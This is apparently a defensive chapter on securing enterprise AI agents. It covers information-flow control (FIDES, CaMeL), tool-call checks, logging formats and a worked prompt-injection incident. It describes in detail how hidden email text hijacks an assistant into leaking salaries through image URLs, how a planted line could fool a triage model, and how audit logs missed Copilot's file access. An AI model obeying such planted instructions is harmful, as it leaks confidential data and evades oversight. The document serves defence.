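An agent that shares an employee's login is hard to shut off without locking out the employee. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from several other companies' platforms can have their own identities in Entra, its system for managing accounts. A security team can then restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps working. For supported platforms, connecting to Microsoft's agent management service also no longer requires storing long-lived keys.

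The application should pass the user's identity to the file store with every search and let the store apply its normal permissions. Some developers instead use an account that can open everything and instruct the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see. That protection fails as soon as someone fools the model. Even with the user's own permissions, instructions hidden in an email to a chief executive could make the model retrieve most of the company's secrets.

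Sandboxing limits the programs that an agent runs on a computer. The operating system confines the agent to a few chosen files and little or no network access, so a planted command to search the disk for passwords finds nothing. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduces tools for building this containment into Windows agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also cannot stop an agent from misusing a tool it is supposed to have, so if the sales assistant can send email from inside its sandbox, it can still send the wrong email.

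### Limits on destinations and outputs

An allow-list specifies where an application may send data and blocks all other destinations. If the assistant may send email only to addresses in the customer's record, it cannot copy in the unknown address in the hidden line, even if the model follows that line's instruction.

The check is harder for web requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) recommends following the whole chain of redirects, because an approved site may forward a request to one that is not on the list. An allow-list also works only if the approved destinations are safe. If an attacker has taken over the customer's real mailbox, the assistant can send confidential files there without breaking the rule. A file-sharing site where anyone can open an account is also a poor choice for the list, because an attacker can receive files there.

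Data can also leak through the answer itself, as in EchoLeak, if the program displaying it fetches an image whose web address contains a secret. The application can prevent this by removing externally hosted images before it displays the answer. Links leak data only if the user clicks them, but the application can still remove links to outside sites or show their full addresses as plain text. This is slightly less convenient for users, although links to the company's own files can stay.

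Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. If an agent can open only 50 customer records an hour, an attacker needs 200 hours to copy 10,000, which gives the company time to notice. The limit doesn't help if the attacker wants only one salary spreadsheet. An attacker can also split a secret across many small requests, so *Silent Egress* suggests looking for patterns across requests as well as limiting each session.

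Rollback means keeping enough history to undo an agent's changes, such as earlier versions of files and deleted records. It works well when an agent wipes a folder, but it cannot undo the leak of a price list emailed to an outsider. The nearest equivalent for email is to hold outgoing messages for a short time, such as five minutes, so that a manager has a chance to cancel one.

### How labels follow data

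Unlike all these limits, information flow control considers what the agent has already read when deciding whether to allow an action. Every piece of data carries a label, the labels combine when data mix, and software checks the combined label before each tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. One part of a label covers secrecy and lists who may read the data. The other covers trust and records whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines items *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result:

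*readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

If either item is untrusted, the result is untrusted too. Suppose the example company labels the material for the manager's request like this:

| Item | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Contract | Manager, lawyers, customer | Trusted |
| Customer's email | Manager, customer | Untrusted |
| Spreadsheet of profit margins | Manager, head of sales | Trusted |
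| All four combined | Manager | Untrusted |

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its details come from trusted data. It may send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise the customer's latest email. The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, starts out trusted and becomes untrusted when the assistant opens the email. The assistant can still write the summary, because FIDES does not count an answer to the user as a consequential action. The hidden line then causes the model to request a tool call that would send the margin spreadsheet to an outside address. The software blocks the call because the request comes from an untrusted context. The second rule would also block it, because the outsider is not allowed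 to read the spreadsheet. Both rules work even if nothing recognises the hidden line as an attack.

The summary can still be wrong, because neither rule would prevent the email from causing the model to report that the customer has already renewed.

A simple version of this system would also stop the assistant from replying to the customer, since the context is untrusted by then. FIDES avoids some of these refusals by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the model that decides what to do. It stores the email under a name, such as "email 1", and gives the planner only the name. If the planner needs a summary, it calls a second model, which can read the email but has no tools. The system stores that summary under another name, and the planner can have the email tool send it to the manager's boss without reading it. Because the planner chose the action and the recipient from trusted data,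 and only the body of the message is untrusted, a company can decide to allow the message to be sent.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the email before it can choose what to do. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. With eight options, an attacker has at most three bits of influence (2³ = 8), which is too little to carry an instruction, but the attacker can still make the model pick the wrong option.

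FIDES also does not stop leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails a supplier only when the budget exceeds $1 million, the supplier learns something about the budget from receiving the email. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against it would block nearly every outside message after the agent had read anything secret.

### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. When Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its rules. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with its rules. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, but the team examined them by hand and concluded that they were not real successes.

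The rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent. What FIDES adds is completed work:

| Harmless tasks completed | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

FIDES completed about two-fifths fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some of these failures happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items. With o1, a stronger model at the time, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the gap would probably be smaller with current models. But other failures were refusals that the designers intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

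The security result depends on correct labels, and the test made labelling easy. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A real company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labelled the notes in its customer records as trusted and forgot that customers can add to them through a web form, the rules would let an attack through.

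### CaMeL and the attempts to reproduce its results

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the same idea to a program. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from untrusted text while the program runs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against a policy before making it. For the sales manager's request, the program might find the customer's latest email, extract the question, look up the renewal date and reply to the address on record. The email can change the text of the reply but cannot add a step that attaches a spreadsheet.

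*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports CaMeL's main result as 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed "with provable security", compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss is much smaller than FIDES's, but later tests of CaMeL found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, ran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

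*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks. With them on, it completed 37.5% with either model and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Since both models scored the same with the policies on, the policies seem to have caused most of the drop, and a better model may not reverse it.

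These figures do not show that the original result was wrong. In the SecureClaw test, CaMeL was connected to the benchmark through an adapter, and banking is an especially hard area for this kind of defence. Banking also has only 16 tasks, so the margin of error on the 37.5% is about 27 percentage points either way. Both teams were promoting their own systems. CaMeL stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks in every test, but how much it reduces task completion is still uncertain.

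Garby and colleagues also found that much of the protection comes from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the task would never call. For example, a request to summarise recent payments produces a program with no step for sending money. Labels matter mainly for the other 47, where the program already uses the tool the attacker needs.

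CaMeL's tracking has two gaps. The first is that it can miss what a program reveals by not making a change. Suppose a program starts with a public note saying "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the note doesn't change, so CaMeL still marks it public even though it now reveals something about the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on the note. The second gap is that CaMeL can retry a program after a refusal, and each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret. Twenty such yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any salary below $1 million to the nearest dollar. To use either gap, an attacker would normally need some influence over the program, which CaMeL's design makes difficult to get.

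### Systems that followed in 2026

Garby and colleagues built Randori on a small programming language of their own and used the proof checker Lean to verify that its label tracking has no such gaps. Randori resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs and completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. The proof covers the tracking, but people still have to assign the labels correctly.

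Randori completes more tasks partly because its programs can mark untrusted data as trusted, a step called endorsement. Both successful attacks used endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment the file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the team turned endorsement off, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind. No label can resolve this, because the user has told the agent to follow a document that somebody else can change. Endorsement does at least leave a line in the program that a reviewer can question.

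*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses the type system of an existing programming language to control where data may go. It blocked every attack except one, which hardly counts as a breach because the agent booked the right hotel and only quoted a review that recommended another. TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without needing two separate models.

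Other systems rely on policies for tool calls. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, one of these, Progent, reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' own tests, while task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. In the SecureClaw comparison, Progent completed as many harmless tasks as SecureClaw but let through 20 more attacks. For many companies, Progent may be a better choice than the stricter designs if the few attacks that succeed cannot reach anything important.

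*Bounded Agents* (2026) covers agents that delegate work to other agents. It recorded no data leaks in tests where the attacker was assumed to have full control of the model. Task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of them.

Tasks that involve several agents or using a screen are harder to protect. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents. Like CaMeL, it can leave a value marked as trusted even though the value depends on a change that the program skipped. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an approved plan runs. If the plan is to offer a discount to any customer who threatens to leave, a customer who makes a false threat will get one.

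An agent that operates a screen has to look at untrusted images to know where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a fake cookie notice misdirected one. The protection also made these agents more expensive to run. The CaMeL version had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use, and the FIDES version 29.6 times, because FIDES resends the full history to the planner at every step.

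For routine requests, such as summarising an email or answering a question from a contract, the example company would lose little by planning before reading. Tasks that depend on outside instructions, such as paying an invoice as its sender asks, need another safeguard.

### How products check tool calls

Most companies will buy tool-call checks rather than build a system like CaMeL. A preview feature in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, security software for laptops and other devices, checks agents running on employees' computers. It depends on hooks, points where an agent pauses and lets another program inspect what it is doing. Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. When Microsoft first documented the feature, it supported two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI.

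In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads a web page with hidden text that tells it to open a file of passwords and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the injection in the tool response and blocks the action before any data leaves. In audit mode, it would record the detection and let the agent continue. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes a similar check for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, its tool for people who don't write code.

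Checking before the action is valuable, but Defender still relies on finding signs of an attack in text, so it can miss attacks or block harmless work, as other detectors do. Microsoft gives no error rates for it.

A rule about the action itself does not have this weakness. Microsoft has also published an open format for such rules, the Agent Control Specification, with eight points at which software can check an agent. In its worked example, the software checks the recipient's address before an email agent sends each message and blocks any external address, whatever led the model to choose it. Rules can also depend on what the agent has read. In another Microsoft example, an agent can safely post meeting notes to the chat service Slack until it has opened a confidential document. The application running the agent has to report what the agent has read, and a rule cannot account for a document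 that the application omits.

OWASP, the foundation behind the list of top risks, has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard. OWASP (2026) announced it on 2 September, although Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the control plane for AI agents*, dates its first public version to 27 May. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines the hooks an agent platform should offer and how safety policies use them, so that a company can apply one policy to agents from different suppliers. CIO Influence reports that a hook runs when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to acting, stores a memory, executes code or starts another agent.

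A common standard for checking a policy before a tool call would fill a gap. MCP, the standard for linking models to tools, has no built-in point for this check, as Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out, so each company or supplier has to add one.

The standard is still at an early stage. *Agent Control Standard*, a public copy of its code repository, describes version 0.1 and schedules version 3 to support refusing or changing actions in MCP and in a protocol that agents use to communicate with each other. That plan may have changed since, but a buyer should still ask whether a product that supports the standard can block a tool call or only record it.

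### Whether people catch what software misses

When a rule is too strict, designers often suggest asking the user for approval instead. For example, the assistant shows the user an email before sending it, and the user approves or rejects it. This works only if users read what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic got better evidence by showing people dangerous commands in a test. According to Hyrax, a website that summarised the results, participants caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

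Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, and it benefits commercially when its agent works with fewer interruptions. The 89% also means little unless we know what share of harmless commands the classifier blocked. A technical command may be harder to judge than the address on an email, but even if the example company's staff caught attacks at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve about 12 of 20.

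In *Bounded Agents*, a simulated approver recovered 5.3 percentage points of task completion, but real people who approve by habit would also let some attacks through.

People may pay more attention to decisions they make less often. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of these users probably just want a different approach, but they seem to be reading the plans.

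*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, identifies three choices in designing user approval: which actions need it, how to alert the user, and whether to ask again when the same action recurs. Suppose the example company's assistant sends 2,000 outside emails a day for 1,000 salespeople. Asking about every email would mean two requests per person per day, nearly all for harmless emails. The company could instead use software to allow plain replies to addresses in the customer records and block any file labelled confidential. If that left 40 emails a day that send an attachment to a new address, each salesperson would see a request about once every five weeks. The request should show the full address, the file name, and whether the address came from the manager or from text in somebody else's email.

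## How do AI alerts and logs feed into existing security operations?

If a sales manager's AI assistant sends a file to a stranger, the security operations centre (SOC) has to find out what the assistant read, what left the company and whether the leak is still going on. The SOC's security information and event management (SIEM) system can help only if the assistant's records are detailed enough to connect to the login, email and network logs.

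### What to record about each request

An alert that contains only "possible prompt injection, 10:02" gives an analyst almost nothing to investigate. The analyst also needs to know who was using the assistant, what it retrieved and what it did next.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to record how their software runs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard field names for generative AI applications, and they cover most of what an investigator needs:

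| Field | What it is for | OpenTelemetry's name |
|---|---|---|
| User | Establishing whose permissions the search used | None in this list |
| Agent | Knowing what to suspend | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| Application | Finding the team that runs it | `gen_ai.workflow.name` |
| Model version | Reproducing what happened | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Session | Connecting one request to the next | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
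| Sources retrieved | Finding the planted text and the exposed files | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Sensitivity labels | Judging how serious the exposure is | None |
| Tool calls | Finding where data went | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Detector score | Deciding what to look at first | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` |
| Action taken | Knowing whether anything blocked the request | None |

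The score field is meant for ratings such as relevance, but it could also hold a detector's score. OpenTelemetry has general fields, outside this list, for identifying the user. A company has to add its own field for file labels or look up each file's label later, when it may have changed.

Some of these fields can be misleading. An application may request "gpt-4" and get its answer from "gpt-4-0613", so an analyst needs the second name to repeat the request. The provider field holds the recording software's best guess, which OpenTelemetry warns may differ from the company that runs the model. Given the hidden forwarding that Dragos found, that field isn't proof of where a prompt went.

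The full text of prompts and outputs is the most useful evidence, but it is also the most dangerous to keep because it includes any salaries and account numbers that appear in them. If the example company's prompts average 10,000 characters, storing all 200,000 would add about 2 gigabytes a day to the SIEM. The fields in the table might take a tenth of that. A sensible compromise is to send those fields to the SIEM and keep the text in a separate store that few people can open, linked by the session identifier.

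### Formats that a SIEM can read

Logs from different systems have to be normalised, which means translated so that the same fact has the same name in every log, before a detection rule can compare them. For example, the AI assistant might record a person as "user", while the proxy records the same person as "client" and the email system records an address.

OpenTelemetry records a request as a trace, with one span for each operation. The manager's request would produce spans for the search, the model call and the email send, nested to show which operation started which.

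The field names in OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not yet stable. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had "Development" status and no official release by 21 August. If an update renames a field, a SIEM rule that searches for the old name will stop finding anything. The company should therefore pin the version it uses and rerun a test attack after each update. Wang also points out that a gateway cannot supply a complete trace, because retrieval and tool calls inside the application may never pass through it.

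The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events such as logins, file access and alerts. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 came out on 16 March 2026 and added a profile for AI operations, which is a set of extra fields that software can attach to an ordinary event. lmodel's *Class*, a third-party rendering of the schema, lists three kinds of event that can carry this profile: API calls, data store activity and program starts. When the assistant queries the customer database, the SIEM would receive a normal database event, which its existing rules can process, plus details of the model and the conversation. Both kinds of detail are optional, so a product can follow the format and still leave them out.

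VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* gives the example of a support chatbot that starts including internal staff guidance in long answers to customers. The new fields would show which model answered, what role each message had and how the token count changed. A sudden rise in tokens could mean that the chatbot received a large hidden prompt or retrieved too much background material. It could also mean that a customer pasted in a long contract, so the rise is only a reason to investigate further.

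OpenTelemetry comes from engineers who keep software running, and OCSF comes from security teams. AWS says the maintainers of the two formats have begun working together. For now, a company that uses both has to map one to the other and check that its SIEM can read the result. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* shows that Google's SIEM gained support for OCSF's detection events in September and November 2025, though the November update covered only some of their fields. Both updates came before the AI profile existed, so a customer should test whether the profile's fields are searchable in the SIEM.

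### Names for the techniques

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It works like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, which many SIEM products use to tag their rules. Each technique has a number and a definition. If every analyst tags hidden instructions in a document as AML.T0051.001, the SOC can find all such cases later, even if different products use different names for them.

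MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives each attack technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" means real attackers have used it. Sending data out through an agent's tools is "Realized", while leaking it through an image in the answer, as in EchoLeak, is "Demonstrated". A SOC with time to write only a few rules could reasonably start with leaks through agent tools.

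The MITRE ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project with 16 companies that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and a move to monthly releases. MITRE also plans to publish the project's code for replaying prompt injection against a company chatbot, which a SOC could use to check that its detection rules fire.

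MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK gained AI-focused techniques on 13 October 2026, so some AI incidents will now fit in the catalogue that SOCs already use. However, labelling an alert with a technique does not give a SOC a way to detect it. MITRE's *Indirect*, the entry for indirect injection in its catalogue of defences, links the technique to no digital artifacts, such as files or network traffic, that a defender could examine. A vendor that claims to "cover" the technique may have only one rule that matches one phrase.

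### Combining three weak signals

Suppose the example company's staff hold 40,000 sessions a day with the assistant, averaging five prompts each. Its injection detector blocks text that scores above 0.95 and only records text that scores between 0.5 and 0.95. The company also records two other signals, and all three occur in harmless sessions:

| Signal | Harmless sessions affected | Per day | Hijacked sessions affected |
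|---|---|---|---|
| Injection score above 0.5 | 0.5% | 200 | 80% |
| Unusual burst of file retrieval | 1% | 400 | 70% |
| Connection to a domain new to the company | 0.5% | 200 | 60% |

The percentages are invented. An analyst who investigated each signal separately would have 800 false alerts a day. If the signals occur independently in harmless sessions, two or more would occur together in about five sessions a day, and all three in one session every 100 days. Among hijacked sessions, 79% would have at least two of the signals and 34% would have all three.

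The company could therefore use this rule:

```
For the same user, within 15 minutes:
  A  injection score of 0.5 or more, and the text was not blocked
  B  files retrieved > 5 times the user's average per session
  C  connection to a domain nobody here contacted in the past 90 days

Any two of A, B, C   ->  open a case for an analyst
A, then B and C      ->  suspend the user's assistant session and open a case
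```

The last line requires A to come first because a planted instruction must reach the model before it can have any effect. In a harmless session the order would be random, so this condition removes about two-thirds of the remaining coincidences.

Assuming independence makes the estimate of false cases too low. A salesperson preparing a bid for a new customer opens a lot of files and visits that customer's website. If 5% of harmless bursts of file access coincided with a visit to a new domain, instead of 0.5%, that pair alone would produce 20 false cases a day instead of two. The company can find such patterns by running the rule on a few months of old logs before using it to suspend anything.

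The rule matches on the user because the session identifier appears only in the assistant's log. If the manager's browser makes the outside connection, the proxy logs just the user, the laptop and the time. If the assistant's server makes the connection on behalf of everyone, the proxy's log lacks the user too, and only a tool-call record that includes the destination can identify the user. Logs can also arrive hours late, so the rule should compare the times when events happened and run again when late records come in.

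### One incident from alert to closure

Suppose an outsider has taken over a customer's mailbox and uses it to email the sales manager. A hidden line in the email tells the company's assistant to search for pay and pricing information and put the results in image URLs. The company has not yet restricted access to the salary spreadsheet, and its assistant still displays images from outside websites.

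| Time | Event | Log | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | The email arrives in a mailbox the assistant searches | Email | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) |
| 10:02 | The manager asks about the renewal, and the assistant retrieves the email, which scores 0.62 | Assistant | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
| 10:03 | The assistant retrieves 180 files, six times the manager's average | Assistant | RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) |
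| 10:04 | The manager's browser fetches three images from an unknown domain | Proxy | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application adds retrieved documents to the prompt. All three signals have now occurred in the required order, so the rule suspends the manager's session and opens a case.

**Triage.** The manager asked about one customer, but the analyst finds that most of the 180 files have nothing to do with that customer. The email's source contains a line of white text on a white background, which confirms that the alert is real. A search of the mail system finds the same message in 12 mailboxes. The assistant has also retrieved it for two other people, but neither case involved a burst or a new domain.

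The analyst should read the assistant's log instead of the chat history on the manager's screen, because MITRE describes attackers who edit or delete chat messages to hide what they did. The analyst should also check the assistant's memory, if it has one, because the assistant can save an injected instruction as a "preference" and reuse it in later sessions, even after the email is gone.

The analyst can contain the attack by switching off outside images for everyone and blocking the new domain at the proxy. This closes the route the attacker used and lets people keep working. It is better than suspending one session, which would protect only one person when the email is in 11 other mailboxes, or suspending the assistant for all 10,000 staff, which would stop the attack but also a lot of work.

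Next, the analyst revokes the tokens that let the assistant act for the manager. In many systems this only prevents renewal, and a token already issued keeps working until it expires, perhaps an hour later. The analyst should therefore suspend the agent first, so that it can't use the token during that time.

The analyst saves a copy of the email as evidence and removes the original from all 12 mailboxes. If the assistant searches a vector database, the passage may remain there and have to be deleted separately. MITRE also describes a version of the attack in which one ordinary database entry contains a second, fake document. The fake document has no entry of its own, so the company has to find and delete the entry that contains it.

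**Assessing the exposure.** The assistant read 180 files, but much less than that left the company. The three image addresses contained 5,400 Base64 characters in total. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so the addresses held about 4,000 characters of ordinary text. Because the company's proxy decrypts web traffic, it recorded the complete addresses. The analyst can decode them to find 60 rows of the salary spreadsheet and the prices from two contracts.

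Without decryption, the company would have had to treat anything in the 180 files as possibly exposed. Labels would have helped sort the files, but the salary spreadsheet had none, so an analyst who looked only at files marked "Confidential" would have missed the most serious exposure. If any of the files contained passwords or API keys, the company should replace those too, since collecting credentials from an assistant's search is another technique in ATLAS. The legal team has to decide whether to notify the 60 employees.

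The owner cuts access to the salary folder from 10,000 people to the 12 who need it. Developers change the assistant so it never displays outside images. A tester then sends a harmless copy of the email to a test account and confirms that the assistant leaks nothing and that the alert still fires.

This one email is weak evidence for lowering the blocking threshold to 0.6. The change would have stopped it, but would also block many more harmless emails every day.

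### How three set-ups connect the parts

Microsoft sells most of these components together. Its tracing library records each detector check under the operation it protects, such as a model call or a tool call, along with details of the agent and the user. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to include a risk category and a severity, but the numerical score is optional, so a rule like the one above, which needs a score of at least 0.5, might have to use the severity instead.

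These records are useful once they reach Defender, Microsoft's XDR product, and Sentinel, its SIEM, which the company is merging into one system. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) sets out what was ready on 17 November. Customers could already use case management, automated response steps ("playbooks"), behaviour analytics and logs from other vendors' products. Several features that matter for AI incidents were still in preview, including normalisation of logs as they arrive and an audit log of the automation's actions, which a SOC will want if it lets a playbook suspend agents. Defender's inventory of agents from Amazon, Google and Anthropic was also in preview.

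Google Cloud records the decisions of its Model Armor filter as part of an agent's trace. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* explains that the prompt and the output each get a span with the decision, a readable reason, the policy that applied and the filters that matched. These spans show directly whether anything was blocked, while OpenTelemetry's own list has no field for this. Google warns that the names used in these spans may change. If Model Armor receives a type of content it doesn't support, it records an error. This isn't a clean result, because the filter never checked the content.

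Google displays these traces in developer tools, but only after a customer turns on tracing for the agent. To use them in the correlation rule, the company may also have to forward them to its SIEM and map the fields.

An open-source set-up could combine NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which runs checks around a model, with OpenTelemetry's software for forwarding logs and a free SIEM such as Wazuh. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* says that the toolkit's standard engine, LLMRails, reconstructs its trace from its own log after the request has finished. Investigators can use that trace, but a rule that reads it can only stop later requests. A newer engine, IORails, creates the trace's spans while the request runs, but NVIDIA calls it experimental and users have to switch it on.

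| | Microsoft | Google Cloud | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's record | Severity and category, with agent and user | Decision, reason and policy | One span for each check |
| Correlation | Defender and Sentinel | A SIEM, once the company forwards the traces | Rules the company writes |
| Ready for general use | Cases, playbooks, behaviour analytics, outside logs | No status given for these traces | LLMRails traces |
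| Preview or experimental | Normalisation on arrival, automation audit log, inventory of outside agents | Field names may change | IORails traces, OpenTelemetry's AI field names |

Microsoft's set-up probably takes the least work for a company whose files, email and laptops are already on Microsoft's systems, because the same identity appears in every log. The open-source set-up gives the most control over what is recorded, but the example company would need at least one engineer to keep it running. Neither vendor publishes figures on how many AI incidents its system detects.

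### Access that never reached the audit log

An investigation can go wrong without anybody noticing if the log is incomplete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving a record in the audit log. Asking Copilot not to include a link to the file was enough to cause this, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

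An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read customer files unseen. Korman noticed it while testing another product and concluded that ordinary requests could also trigger it by chance. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Microsoft confirmed the fault, rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. It assigned no public vulnerability number and told Korman it had no plans to inform customers, because they had nothing to install. That policy is reasonable for most flaws in a cloud service, but not for this one, because anyone who had relied on the log in an investigation or a lawsuit needed to know that it might be incomplete. Tony Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, wrote on 22 August that the records now included the SharePoint files Copilot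 used for its answers.

Detection rules written for human activity can miss file access by an AI assistant, even when the log is complete. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual "file accessed" event. A rule that counts only "file accessed" events would have missed all 180 files in the example.

A second gap affected changes to agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog found the gap in late August 2025. Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log four kinds of change that its documentation said it logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off its conversation log, publish the new version and then question it anonymously from outside. None of these steps would have left the expected record.

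Microsoft fixed all four by October. In November, changes to the login requirement and to the conversation log were missing again. Those are the two changes such an attacker would most want to hide. They were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Knowles suggests searching for related traces, such as sign-ins to the tool, which at least show who was using it at the time.

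Both findings concern one supplier, whose products researchers examine more than most. Other suppliers may have similar gaps that nobody has looked for. A company can check for gaps by having a test account perform a known action every day, such as summarising a certain file without a link, and confirming the next day that the record exists. Datadog's team allowed 24 hours before counting a record as missing. The company can also monitor the total number of retrievals logged. If 200,000 prompts a day retrieve six items each, the log should gain about 1.2 million retrievals a day, and a sudden fall to 900,000 with the same number of prompts would need an explanation.

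### Using AI to triage alerts

Many SOCs now use language models to triage alerts. The model collects related logs, summarises what happened and suggests whether to close or escalate the case. AWS describes a design in which one agent coordinates others that fetch the written procedure, look up business context and search the logs. Another AWS post describes how the trading company eightcap built its SOC around such agents. AWS gives no error rates for either.

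The best-known measurements come from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. In a randomised trial from January 2024, experienced analysts using its Security Copilot were 22% faster and 7% more accurate on a set of security tasks. Later that year, Microsoft researchers reported in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* that companies that adopted the tool resolved incidents about 30% faster on average. The second figure comes from live operations, but early adopters may be improving in other ways too. Both studies tested models that are now old, and current models would probably save more time.

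Neither study measured how often a model closes a real attack by mistake, which matters most if the model works without an analyst. Suppose the example company's detector raises 219 alerts a day, of which 19 are real, and a triage model closes 90% of the false ones but also 5% of the real ones. Analysts would then see 38 alerts, nearly half of them real. At five minutes each, their work would fall from 18 hours a day to about three. However, they would never see about one real attack a day that the detector had caught, in addition to those it missed.

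An attacker can try to raise that 5%. The alert about the manager's request contains the customer's email, so the triage model has to read it. A second hidden line in the email could state that the message is part of an approved security test and the case needs no action. File names, web addresses and program names in a log can also contain text that an attacker chose.

OCSF defines every field consistently, which stops a model from confusing the sender with the recipient. AWS argues that AI therefore "doesn't misinterpret data" in OCSF, but a correctly labeled message body can still contain a lie, and the format does nothing to prevent that.

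A triage agent may also be a better target for attackers than the assistant it monitors. It can search the logs of all 10,000 staff, including their prompts if the company stores them, and some designs also let it look up suspicious web addresses. An agent with both abilities meets the three conditions in Willison's warning: it has access to private data, it reads text from strangers and it can send data out.

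The company can limit this risk the same way it would for other agents. The triage model can have read-only access and no internet connection. It can be given the structured fields first and the attacker's text only when needed. Ordinary software can send every case with all three signals to a person, whatever the model recommends. The SOC should also plant test alerts, some containing an instruction to close the case, and count how many the model closes. If it closes 2% of the alerts without the instruction and 30% of those with it, it isn't ready to close cases by itself.

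### Who is in charge of the response

The manager's incident involves at least three teams. The SOC has the alert, the application team can change the assistant, and the data owner decides who may open the salary folder. Each can reasonably think the main problem is another team's responsibility.

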